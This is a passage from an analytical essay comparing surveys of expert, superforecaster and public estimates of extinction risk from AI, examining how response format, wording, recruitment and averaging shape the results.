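If both groups' estimates fell by the same factor, the experts' estimate would still be eight times the superforecasters'. In the critic's scenario, the superforecasters' estimate ends up slightly higher than the experts'. The last row shows that the gap would also close if superforecasters ignored the format and experts were only mildly sensitive to it, far less than the public was.

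The XPT's other results give the employee's view some support. The median superforecaster put extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%, or 1 in a million, and the median AI expert put it at 0.02%. The percentage scale evidently didn't stop either group from giving estimates far below 1% when they thought a risk was that small. It therefore seems very unlikely that changing the format would lower either group's estimates 600,000-fold, but it might still lower them ten-fold.

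The employee's argument applies less clearly to ESPAI. Many of the XPT's AI experts had thought about extinction before the tournament, whereas only about one in ten ESPAI respondents had thought extensively about smarter-than-human AI. Machine learning researchers work with probabilities all the time, which should help, but their views may be less settled than those of the XPT's specialists and closer in that respect to the public's.

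AI Impacts offers some evidence on whether the lower numbers are what people would believe on reflection. If they are, researchers who had thought more about AI risk should give lower estimates, since they would have had time to compare it with other rare events. In ESPAI, the respondents who had thought most about how advanced AI would affect society gave estimates about as high as everyone else's, or slightly higher.

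This is evidence, though not very strong, that a little reflection doesn't sharply lower the 5% estimate. Researchers who already fear AI are more likely to spend time thinking about it, which would raise the estimates of those who had thought about it most and could hide a drop caused by reflection. Thinking about smarter-than-human machines is also quite different from comparing their dangers with lightning. And the median was 5% even among respondents who had thought about the subject only a little or very little, some of whom couldn't remember thinking about it at all. An answer that people can reach with so little thought could easily just mean "unlikely".

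AI Impacts makes two further points that are harder to dispute. It knows of only one case in which researchers have observed the enormous fall. Even if such falls turned out to be common among people with quantitative training, someone would still have to show that the lower answers are more accurate.

### Testing the formats for accuracy

Nobody can check an estimate of extinction by 2100, but researchers can test a response format on questions with known answers. Karger described a large experiment, led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov, on how people forecast events with low and middling probabilities. The experimenters can ask one random group for the chance of dying from a falling fridge as a percentage and another as "1 in X", then see which group comes closer to the official statistics. By September 2024, they had collected forecasts from a few hundred people. Some formats were producing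 more accurate answers, but Karger didn't know whether the result would hold in a larger sample.

A format that works for questions about falling fridges may not work for questions about AI. Karger suggested working up to the harder questions in stages, for example by asking about the chance that lightning will kill a random person 50 years from now. Respondents can start from past records, but they also have to consider how technology might change the risk. If one format keeps producing better answers as the questions become more speculative, there would be more reason to trust it on extinction.

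Readers of the XPT's results have proposed other formats. Respondents could first choose a range, such as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and then narrow it down. This would make them consider the order of magnitude without showing them any particular rare event. Surveyors could also point out what people's answers imply and let them revise. For example, someone who puts extinction from AI at 2% and from all causes at 2.1% would learn that they had attributed about 95% of the extinction risk to AI.

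The Institute is also testing formats on the experts and superforecasters in its LEAP panel. In late 2025, a researcher who co-wrote the panel's first report said that its surveys included tests of framing and of the setting in which people answer, and that the team would publish more about these tests.

LEAP had already faced a different problem with response formats, when its first report presented a predicted vote share as a probability. The report put the average expert's probability of rapid AI progress by 2030 at 23%, but panelists had predicted what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of what had happened. Someone who expects 30% of the panel to choose a scenario should answer 30%, whether they are 99% sure of that share or only 51% sure. After critics pointed this out, the Institute rewrote the result as a prediction about the panel's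 votes.

### Words, lists and free recall

Most opinion polls on AI don't ask for a number at all. The public's answers in the main formats look like this.

| Format | Survey | What people answered about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | XPT public survey, US and UK graduates, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 2% |
| "1 in X", with examples | XPT follow-up, same graduates | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 1 in 30 million |
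| Numerical likelihood | Rethink Priorities, US | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median about 15%, most common answer about 1% |
| Verbal likelihood | YouGov, US, October 2025 | AI destroying humanity | 53% "somewhat" or "very" likely |
| Up to three choices from a list | YouGov, Britain, 2023 | Most likely causes of extinction | About 17% chose robots or AI |
| Free recall | Existential Risk Observatory, US and Netherlands | Top three causes of extinction by 2100 | About 7% (US) and 11% (Netherlands) named AI |
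| Free recall | Rethink Priorities, Britain, 2024 | Top three causes of extinction in the next 100 years | 9% named AI |

Depending on the row, a journalist could report that most people expect extinction from AI, that the typical person considers it unlikely, or that fewer than one in ten people think of it. The rows don't contradict each other, because the first three give a probability and the last four give a share of people.

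#### "Somewhat likely" and "concerned"

To turn the 53% in YouGov's poll into a median probability, we would need to know how high a probability has to be before people call it "somewhat likely", and that cutoff varies from person to person. Suppose seven people put the risk at 0%, 1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, which gives a median of 5%. If they all use "somewhat likely" for anything from 5% up, a pollster will report that 57% of them think the outcome is at least somewhat likely. If they all reserve the phrase for 20% and above, the pollster will report 29%, even though their beliefs are the same.

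*Words or Numbers?* (2025), an experiment on how people respond to uncertainty, fixes the meaning of such words in advance, pairing "unlikely" with 25% and "exceptionally unlikely" with 1%. On that scale, the median estimate of 25% from the AI safety leaders at the 2026 summit is "unlikely", even though it is the highest of the headline medians. A pollster who offered those leaders only words might have concluded that they weren't very worried.

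The same experiment suggests that people don't treat a phrase and the matching number as equivalent. Participants set a reservation price, the point at which they would just be willing to make a deal. Those who saw "about as likely as not" set prices about 13 units lower, on average, than those who saw 50%. The difference between "exceptionally unlikely" and 1% was about half a unit, with a standard error of more than 10. That estimate is too imprecise to show whether words and numbers diverge for rare events, the case that matters most for extinction.

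An answer of "concerned" is even harder to convert into a probability, because concern depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. A parent who puts extinction at 1% might be very concerned. Khan gave about 15% while calling herself an optimist. News coverage of AI can also raise the share of people who say they are concerned without anyone changing their probability estimate.

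#### Naming AI without a prompt

Free recall is the only one of these formats that doesn't suggest AI to respondents as a cause of extinction. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to list three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years". The most common answer was climate change (58%), followed by nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction (42%) and pandemics (37%). A quarter named asteroids and other cosmic events, and 9% named AI, about the same share as named natural disasters.

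When YouGov gave British respondents a list to choose from in 2023, about 17% chose AI, almost twice the share who named it in Rethink Priorities' survey, while 38% chose climate change, a smaller share than in Rethink Priorities' survey. YouGov's respondents chose about two items each and Rethink Priorities' nearly always gave three, which should have lowered every figure in YouGov's poll, so the rise for AI needs another explanation. Rethink Priorities suggests two but can't distinguish between them. People may not think of AI unprompted but find it plausible when they see it on a list, or they may think of it but worry that writing it down would look silly.

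A free-recall result also depends on how researchers sort the answers. Rethink Priorities used a language model to categorize each answer, then checked the categories by hand. "Robots" counted as AI, but general references to technology had their own category. An answer of "war" would have counted as war even if the respondent was picturing autonomous weapons.

Because people could give only three answers, whether they named AI depended partly on what else worried them. Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to mention AI, although the party's manifesto hadn't raised the subject. They were also much less likely than other voters to mention climate change, which Rethink Priorities thinks may simply have left them with room for another answer.

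The share of respondents who name AI shows where it ranks among the risks they can think of, but very little about how likely they think it is. Someone who puts extinction from AI at 5% won't name it if they put nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic at 6% each. Respondents who think extinction is practically impossible might still name AI because they have to write something in the form's three spaces.

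The 9% figure rules out only a median above 25%, and no group's headline median is higher than that. This limit assumes that the people who didn't name AI all listed the three causes they considered most likely, and that only one cause can be responsible for extinction. Each of the three must then be at least as likely as AI in their view. If they give AI a probability of p, the four causes together come to at least 4p, which can't exceed 100%, so p can't be more than 25%. Since 91% of people didn't name AI, the median can't be more than 25% either. The limit doesn't hold if some people forgot about AI and would have ranked it highly with a reminder.

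#### Open-ended questions to researchers

Researchers' answers to open-ended questions need the same caution. A large survey of AI researchers that O'Donovan and colleagues published in 2025 included an open-ended question. It had about 4,250 respondents, 53% more than ESPAI had in 2023, but only 4% of the people contacted replied, compared with 15% for ESPAI. This comparison comes from AI Impacts, which made it to defend its own methods.

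Open-ended questions about AI risk can understate concern about extinction, because people may write only about the risks they consider most probable, most urgent or closest to their work. A researcher who thinks AI is 90% likely to spread misinformation and 5% likely to cause extinction or disempowerment might mention only misinformation. They would be counted as unconcerned about extinction in an open-ended survey, even though their 5% estimate would match the median answer in ESPAI 2023.

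ESPAI's respondents may include many people who would give a probability of extinction if asked but wouldn't bring it up themselves. Nearly all of them gave a probability when asked about extinction or disempowerment, yet AI Impacts says that AI researchers commonly seem more concerned about other problems. A survey team could test how often people who don't mention extinction would give it a probability of zero. The team could ask the open-ended question first, then ask the same people for a probability, and compare the estimates of those who had mentioned extinction with those of the people who hadn't.

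## How far apart are the groups when they answer the same question?

The best test of whether two groups really disagree is to compare their answers to the same question, with the same outcome, deadline and response format. Differences in wording then can't explain a gap between their answers. The gap must come from who the respondents are, when they answered, how they read the question, or what they believe.

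The Forecasting Research Institute has asked several groups the same questions about AI risk in two projects, the XPT in 2022 and LEAP since 2025. The XPT asked about extinction. LEAP has asked about AI killing more than 10% of humanity, but its published summaries contain no question about extinction.

### The 2022 tournament

The 169 participants in the XPT were 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists, 32 of whom worked on AI. They worked through 59 questions in four stages between June and October 2022. They forecast alone at first and then joined teams, and superforecasters and specialists argued with each other only in the later stages. The Institute asked everyone to explain their forecasts in writing and let them revise them until 31 October.

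The Institute paid participants for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that helped others forecast better. Rewarding accuracy is difficult for questions about 2100, since nobody could collect a prize if humanity went extinct. For long-run questions, the Institute therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict each other's answers and earn rewards for coming close. This rewards people for understanding others' views, which may not mean they understand the risk well.

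The members of the public were college graduates who answered some of the tournament's questions, with the same wording, in a separate survey. Unlike the tournament's participants, they did not work in teams, debate or spend months reading.

These are the medians for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with the superforecasters' median.

| Group | Median | Ratio to superforecasters | Gap in percentage points |
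|---|---|---|---|
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 12.5 | 4.37 |
| AI experts | 3% | 8 | 2.62 |
| Nuclear and biorisk experts | 2% | 5 | 1.62 |
| Public (US and UK graduates) | 2% | 5 | 1.62 |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | – | – |

The AI experts' median is eight times the superforecasters' under one wording and in one format. That ratio ranges from 1.3 to 26 across the 95% confidence interval for the AI experts' median, with the superforecasters' median held fixed. The Institute's follow-up survey found a nine-fold gap, but most of the respondents were the same people, so we can't infer from it how different experts would have answered.

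Whether the public agrees with the specialists depends on the deadline. The public's 2% is similar to the specialists' estimate, but for extinction by 2030 the public's median was 0.001%, 20 times lower than the AI experts' and ten times higher than the superforecasters'. The Forecasting Research Institute later found that both tournament groups had predicted short-run events much more accurately than the graduates in the public sample. Graduates with better short-run accuracy tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk, so the public's median might have been lower if more of them had been good at forecasting.

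Specialists and superforecasters were also far apart on nuclear weapons. The nuclear experts' median for extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 was 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%, which is close to the eight-fold gap on AI. Some of the AI gap may therefore have little to do with AI. Specialists might overrate the dangers they study, or superforecasters might give lower numbers to anything that has never happened. The first explanation can't account for all of the gap, because the nuclear and biorisk experts gave AI a median five times the superforecasters' even though AI isn't their field.

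### Why did the two sides stay apart?

The groups' medians hardly moved towards each other during the tournament, even though participants had a financial incentive to persuade and be persuaded. Karger and colleagues say this would be puzzling if the forecasters were Bayesian agents, who revise their beliefs exactly as far as the evidence warrants. It is less puzzling if they mostly looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, which is easier to do when nobody will check the answer for decades. In line with this explanation, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated other people's long-run estimates.

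Some participants have suggested more ordinary reasons. By the time the two groups met, they had already been forecasting for months, and the organisers no longer required them to post in the discussions. One participant said that only about a third of his group took part in the debate. Another wished he could have set up calls, because he had rarely seen anyone change their mind in a comment thread. A superforecaster complained that the organisers had spread people's attention over too many questions instead of focusing it on a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability.

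So the tournament doesn't show that the gap would survive a thorough discussion. The 2023 collaboration suggests it might, since eight weeks of discussion barely moved the sceptics, but its organisers had deliberately recruited people who disagreed.

More attention to short-run questions might not have helped either. The Institute's later study of accuracy found that AI-concerned and sceptical experts had made very similar predictions about the near future, and that an expert's short-run accuracy had no meaningful relationship to their estimate of long-run risk. Two people who expect much the same events over the next three years can't settle a disagreement about 2100 by checking whose predictions came true.

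### How much do people within a group agree?

The medians don't show how widely people's answers vary. One analyst plotted the individual XPT answers and found that, among the 88 superforecasters, the highest estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 100 billion times the lowest. This is the same ratio as between 10% and 1 in a trillion.

This range leaves out people who answered exactly zero. A logarithmic scale can't show zero, so the analyst plotted those answers at 1 in a quadrillion, left them out of the standard deviations, and kept them in the medians. Some of these people may have thought extinction was impossible, while others may have rounded down a very small number. How the zeros are handled matters a lot for the range. The median is the same wherever they are plotted, because each zero still counts as one low answer.

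A range also depends only on the highest and lowest answers. A comment on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* gives a steadier measure for the XPT's specialists and superforecasters together. After leaving out seven people, the commenter puts the 5th percentile at about 1 in a million and the 95th at 37%, so the middle 90% of answers still span a factor of almost 400,000.

The AI experts agreed with each other more than the superforecasters did. All but two of the 29 AI experts gave answers between about 1 in 1,000 and near certainty, spread fairly evenly across the logarithmic scale. The 15 general existential risk experts were closer still, within one or two orders of magnitude. The AI experts agreed only about the distant deadline, though, and their answers for 2030 covered about ten orders of magnitude.

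An eight-fold gap is slightly less than one order of magnitude, so it is small compared with these spreads. To see how much the groups might overlap, suppose that answers follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude for the AI experts and two for the superforecasters. These are round numbers for illustration. If we pick one person from each group at random, the chance that the AI expert gives the higher estimate is:

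- P(AI expert higher) = Φ(0.9 ÷ √(1² + 2²)) = Φ(0.40) ≈ 66%

Here 0.9 is the distance between the medians in orders of magnitude, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The superforecaster would be the more worried of the two in about one pair in three. Knowing someone's group would improve our guess about their estimate only slightly.

Machine learning researchers also differ widely among themselves. Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that in the December 2024 survey, a quarter of respondents gave extinction or disempowerment a 1% chance or less and another quarter gave it 25% or more. His conclusion that the field can't agree on anything is a little too strong, since about half of the respondents gave answers between those figures and so agree that the risk is neither negligible nor likely. But the upper figure is 25 times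 the lower, and that ratio is three times the one between the XPT's AI experts and superforecasters.

A difference between medians can still be real when two groups overlap this much. The difference means that one group's answers tend to be higher, just as men tend to be taller than women although many women are taller than many men. But a median doesn't show that the members of a group agree. "Superforecasters put the risk at 0.38%" wrongly suggests a consensus, since some of them were sure that extinction wouldn't happen and others thought it a serious possibility.

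### Does the same wording mean the same thing to everyone?

Two groups may interpret the same question differently, and if they tend to, the gap between their estimates won't be purely a disagreement about risk.

The XPT's participants also saw background material on AI that listed seven earlier forecasts and surveys, four of which gave exactly 5%. One reader of the results suspects that specialists were afraid to stray far from this number, while superforecasters were better at ignoring it. If so, part of the eight-fold gap would come from how the two groups react to an anchor. A participant who put the risk of extinction from AI at 22% thinks the material instead held estimates down, because it presented estimates of around 10% as the pessimistic view and people didn't want to go higher and look even crazier. Either effect is possible, and the Institute could have measured them by hiding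 the list from some participants.

Careless reading is another problem. One participant recalled a forecaster who was asked how many future humans would live and gave a number below 100. That forecaster probably misunderstood the question. A few such people wouldn't move a median far, but they could easily give the most extreme answers in a range that covers 11 orders of magnitude.

#### What counts as a catastrophe caused by AI?

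LEAP gives better evidence about differences in how the groups read a question, because it collects long written explanations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel that will answer questions for three years. AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public all get the same questions. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and together wrote more than 460,000 words of explanation.

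In the survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about catastrophes directly caused by AI and about catastrophes from any cause. Some panelists who attributed most of the total risk to AI argued that it is becoming so entangled with every other danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Panelists who attributed less to AI treated the other dangers as separate. If two people both see a 2% chance that a faulty AI warning system will start a nuclear war, but only one counts it as an AI catastrophe, their answers about AI will differ by two percentage points even though they expect the same thing to happen.

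People also interpret the panel's scenarios for AI progress very differently. In the slow scenario for 2030, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, and AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. One critic thought there was much less than a 0.1% chance that AI would get this far by 2030. A LEAP report author replied that other people believed the slow scenario had already happened. When people who disagree this much estimate the probability of catastrophe "if progress is slow", some are imagining a surprising leap in technology and others the present day.

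#### When a share of votes became a probability

The clearest case of one question being read in several ways led to LEAP's 2025 correction. The Institute had presented a prediction that "rapid progress" would get 23% of panelists' votes as a 23% chance that it would happen. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal shows why the two quantities differ.

The following example adapts one of titotal's. Someone thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. If it happens, they expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, they expect 20% to choose it anyway. LEAP scored answers by squared error, which punishes large misses heavily, and under that rule the best forecast is the average share:

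- Expected share = 23% × 90% + 77% × 20% ≈ 36%

If LEAP had scored answers by absolute error, the best forecast would have been 20%, the share in the more likely case. Under either rule, the best answer differs from the person's actual belief about rapid progress, which is 23%.

titotal doubts that many panelists did this calculation. The question took up three and a half pages, most of it describing the scenarios, and it didn't repeat at the end what people had to predict. At least one superforecaster on the panel has said that he misread it.

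Two groups with the same beliefs could give different answers if they interpreted the question differently. Suppose the public ignored the part about votes and gave their own probability of rapid progress, while the experts predicted the vote. If everyone in both groups held the beliefs in the example, the public would answer 23% and the experts 36%, a gap of 13 percentage points.

The Institute corrected its report but defended the question, because it can check a prediction about votes in 2030, whereas people may still disagree then about how fast progress has been. It also said that the error didn't affect the report's main findings. titotal accepts that some questions should be checkable, but would have asked for people's own probability as well. Asking for both seems right, because nobody can infer a respondent's own belief from the share they predict without knowing how much they trust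 the panel.

A later question avoids the confusion between shares and probabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists gave the probability that more than half of them would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Their answers still depend partly on how they expect the panel to judge this.

### Experts, superforecasters and the public in 2026

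The 2026 catastrophe question is the closest LEAP has come to the XPT's question about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results gives only the experts' medians, so it doesn't show how far apart the three groups were. The Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that when experts weren't given a scenario for AI progress, their medians were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Both figures fall between the experts' estimates for slow and rapid progress, and both are what we would expect from someone who thought rapid progress had about a 25% chance and slow progress had the rest.

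All three groups answered a question about a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The table shows their answers alongside some of the panel's answers from April and May 2026 about AI's progress and benefits.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 (median) | 62% | 70% | 35% |
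| Year when AI can do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success (median) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| AI's importance by 2040, where electricity scores 8 and the rise of humans scores 10 (mean) | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Share who expect AI to be good for the US over the next 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

In the XPT, the AI experts gave the highest estimate, followed by the public and then the superforecasters. For LEAP's smaller disaster, the superforecasters gave the highest estimate and the public gave the lowest.

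The ratios look small because probabilities can't exceed 100%. If one group says 62%, another group's figure can be at most 1.6 times as high. Odds, which divide the chance that something happens by the chance that it doesn't, have no such limit. The superforecasters' 70% is odds of 2.3 to 1 and the experts' 62% is 1.6 to 1, so the superforecasters' odds are about 1.4 times the experts'. In the XPT, the AI experts' odds of extinction were eight times the superforecasters'. So even when measured in odds, the order of the two groups has reversed, and the gap is much smaller than it was in the XPT.

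The severity of the outcome probably explains much of this. Killing everyone alive today would mean about 160 million times as many deaths as a disaster that kills 50 people. A superforecaster could expect a serious AI accident in the next 25 years and still think AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found that panelists most often expected the smaller disaster to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, which don't require an AI that wants or is able to kill everyone. Experts and superforecasters also agreed that if the smaller disaster happens, it is as likely as not to happen by 2035.

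The other possibility is that superforecasters have become more worried about AI since 2022, or at least more impressed by it. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI's importance twice, nine months apart. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 points, the experts' by 0.20 and the public's by 0.07. In the XPT, superforecasters had given about a 20% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare by 2050 that AGI existed. In 2026, LEAP's superforecasters gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100, with a median date of 2047 if so. This implies roughly a 40% chance by 2047, about double the earlier figure, although the two questions define AGI differently and different sets of superforecasters answered them.

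The superforecaster who complained about the number of XPT questions thought many of his colleagues had dismissed recent AI progress as hype. He guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact this century came from disagreement about how powerful it would become. LEAP's experts and superforecasters no longer seem to disagree much about that, so if he was right, the eight-fold gap on extinction risk should have narrowed.

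The 2023 collaboration is a reason to doubt it, because its two sides agreed about the arrival of powerful AI but still disagreed enormously about whether that AI would kill us. Experts, superforecasters and the public already answer the same LEAP surveys, so the Institute could measure how far apart they are now by asking them the XPT's extinction question word for word.

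## How much do recruitment, survey date and averaging matter?

Surveys with identical wording can still get very different answers. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Kestin and Soares compare how several groups responded to it. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with it in 2024, 70% of 1,001 US voters in July 2023, and 93% of the audience at the Harvard book event in March 2026. These differences must come mostly from who answered and when.

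If the three polls had worded their questions differently, most readers would have mistakenly blamed the wording for the different results. Readers can also wrongly conclude that wording doesn't matter. If a broad question doubles a group's estimates, but the surveyors happen to recruit unusually calm people whose estimates are half as high, the two effects cancel out. The choice of average can also create or hide a gap, even when the answers are the same.

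### Whom the surveys reached

Surveys of AI experts recruited respondents in very different ways. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of them authors at the NeurIPS conference. The table compares that survey with some of the others.

| Survey | Who could answer | Answers | Response rate |
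|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023 | Authors from six AI venues | 2,778 | 15% |
| Field 2025 | Mostly authors from one AI conference | 111 | 10% |
| Bensinger 2021 | People working on long-term AI risk | 44 | 38% |
| AI safety leaders 2026 | Summit attendees | 59 who agreed to publication | – |
| Harvard audience 2026 | About 180 people at a talk | 89 both before and after | 49% |

A high response rate doesn't make a survey representative of AI experts. Bensinger's response rate was more than twice ESPAI's, but everyone on his list already worked on AI risk. Replies from all 117 would have improved only his estimate of that group's views.

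People who expect disaster have a reason to go into safety work, and this alone can produce a large gap between safety researchers' estimates and other people's. Suppose 10,000 graduates are equally knowledgeable about AI, and 500 of them put the risk at 30% while the other 9,500 put it at 2%. If a fifth of the worried group and one in 200 of the others take safety jobs, the safety field will have 100 worried people and about 48 others. Its median estimate will be 30%, 15 times the median for all the graduates.

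Career choice could also lower machine learning researchers' estimates, as Kestin and Soares point out, because someone who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone may not want to help build it. Career choice could therefore widen the gap between the two professions' estimates by raising one and lowering the other.

Other features of Bensinger's survey could also have raised its median. Its title was "Existential risk from AI", so people knew the subject before they decided whether to answer, and many would have known that Bensinger himself thought the risk was high. He acknowledged that this might have influenced them. But the answers were lower than he had expected. He had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would put the risk from unsolved technical problems above 10%, and only 11 of the 19 respondents in that group did.

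The 2026 summit's results cover only people who were invited and agreed to the release of their answers. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their agreement with a particular set of views, and guessed that these people represented about 30% of thinking on AI safety. Another thought the summit might have under-represented some groups, including campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine learning researchers. The median of 25% would probably have been higher with more campaigners and lower with more academics. The attendees surely lean towards high estimates compared with AI experts in general, but it is hard to say which way they lean compared with others in AI safety.

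In the XPT, one reader of the tournament's report noted that 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruists, against 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and many of its members consider AI a leading threat. To see whether this could explain the eight-fold gap on extinction, suppose that attendees' answers are k times as high as those of otherwise similar people. If we average the answers on a logarithmic scale, attendance creates this gap between the groups:

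- Gap = k^(0.42 − 0.09) = k^0.33

An eight-fold gap would require k to be more than 500, which seems too large. However, the 42% covers all the experts, including those who study nuclear weapons and pandemics. If all 29 AI experts had attended a meetup, a ten-fold difference would be enough. The result depends on how many of them attended, and attendance may only be a sign that someone was already worried.

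### ESPAI's checks for non-response bias

ESPAI has the best evidence on whether the people who replied differ from those who didn't. Grace and colleagues described the topic in their invitation only as the future of AI progress, offered $50 for taking part, and sent at least four reminders. Afterwards they looked up public information on 369 people who replied and 589 who didn't. People in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average invitee. The figure was 66% for women, 69% for people with at least 1,000 citations, and 84% for people in Asia.

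These imbalances probably didn't raise the median of 5%. Industry researchers and academics both gave a median of 5%, so a larger share of industry researchers would change little. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates gave a median of 10%, so the overall estimate might have been higher if more of them had replied. Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of those invited.

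Demographic data can't show whether people who worry about AI were more willing to reply. AI Impacts thinks that safety researchers probably were, since a few wrote to check that their colleagues had received an invitation. But only 10.3% of respondents said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest, which limits how much safety researchers could have skewed the results. On ESPAI's long-run question, 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Even if that group included everyone with a particular interest and we removed them all, 53% of the remaining respondents would have given at least 5%, and the median would still be 5%.

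The other 85% of invitees are a bigger unknown. For the median of everyone invited to fall below 5%, the share of non-respondents who would answer 5% or more has to be low enough to bring the overall share under half:

- 15% × 57.8% + 85% × share < 50%
- share < 48.6%

So non-respondents wouldn't have to differ much from respondents for the true median to be below 5%. It would be if 48% of them would give at least 5%, compared with 57.8% of respondents. The true median might not be far below 5%, though, and AI Impacts has a good reason to doubt that interest in AI risk produced the result: respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median. But those respondents had also chosen to take the survey. AI Impacts suggests offering some people much more than $50, which would bring in researchers who normally ignore such invitations.

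A few people decline the survey because of their opinions. In the 2024 round, AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they had declined. Only 12 did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as drawing attention from present risks to long-term ones. If sceptics decline for this reason, ESPAI's estimates are too high, but 12 people out of tens of thousands are too few to estimate by how much.

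### Do experts who know more about AI risk worry more?

In ESPAI, respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a slightly higher median estimate for extinction or disempowerment (9%) than those who had thought about them little or very little (5%). Answers cluster at 5% and 10%, so the gap may come from a small difference in how many people chose 10%.

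A table in the same paper shows a much bigger effect, but its figures must contain an error. In it, 71% of the 1,113 respondents who had thought more about the subject gave an extremely bad outcome over a 10% chance, compared with 34% of the 621 who had thought less. Another table gives both groups a median of 5% for that outcome, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%. The two shares also add up to about 1,000 people, when only about 1,030 of all 2,704 respondents gave 10% or more. That would leave about 30 such answers among the other 970 respondents, or 3%, although most of them had presumably thought about the subject a moderate amount.

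Field found larger differences between professions, but asked people how much they agreed with statements rather than for probabilities. These are the average answers on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
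| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers disagreed strongly with the first three statements, while the other groups were close to neutral. But safety researchers were only 9.3% of the sample, about ten people, and most came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge.

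All three groups tended to agree that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Across the whole sample, 77% agreed with this, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both. Someone can consistently hold both views, for example by thinking that the risk is 1%, that newspapers make it sound like 50%, and that 1% is still too high.

Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the theory that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. In the detailed results, 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name, and the other 37% knew at least a little about it. This conflicts with the paper's summary, which says that only 21% had heard of it. A third of respondents had never heard of the alignment problem,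 the question of how to make AI systems do what people want, or had heard only the name.

The least concerned participants were also the least familiar with these ideas, and Field concludes that better communication should start with the basic concepts. That would help if unfamiliarity causes the lack of concern. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and safety researchers learn the terms through their work. About ten worried safety researchers who know all the terms could create some of the correlation, even if familiarity made no difference among everyone else.

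The Harvard event offers some evidence on whether hearing the arguments changes people's estimates, because Kestin and Soares questioned the same people before and after the talk. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, 60% moved to a higher band and nobody moved to a lower one. Their average estimate rose by 12 percentage points. Of the ten self-described experts, two moved down and nobody moved up. So hearing the case for danger can raise a newcomer's estimate, at least for an hour. But no comparison group heard a different talk, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

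Before the event, attendees who knew more about the arguments were no more worried than those who knew less. Knowledge and worry could still be related in the wider population. People new to the arguments who weren't worried had little reason to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so the newcomers who came were probably more worried than most newcomers.

### Why was the Harvard audience so much more worried?

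The audience's median answer before the event was in the 40% to 60% band, and Kestin and Soares treat it as 50%. That is ten times the median for the ESPAI question they adapted. The table lists the five differences they name and the likely effect of each.

| Difference | ESPAI 2023 | Harvard 2026 | Likely effect on the Harvard estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-selection | Emails with a vague description | A talk with an alarming title | Higher |
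| Population | AI researchers | Mostly people working outside academia or retired | Unclear |
| Assumption | None | AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded" | Higher |
| Format | Any percentage | Seven bands with verbal labels | Unclear |
| Date | October 2023 | March 2026 | Probably higher |

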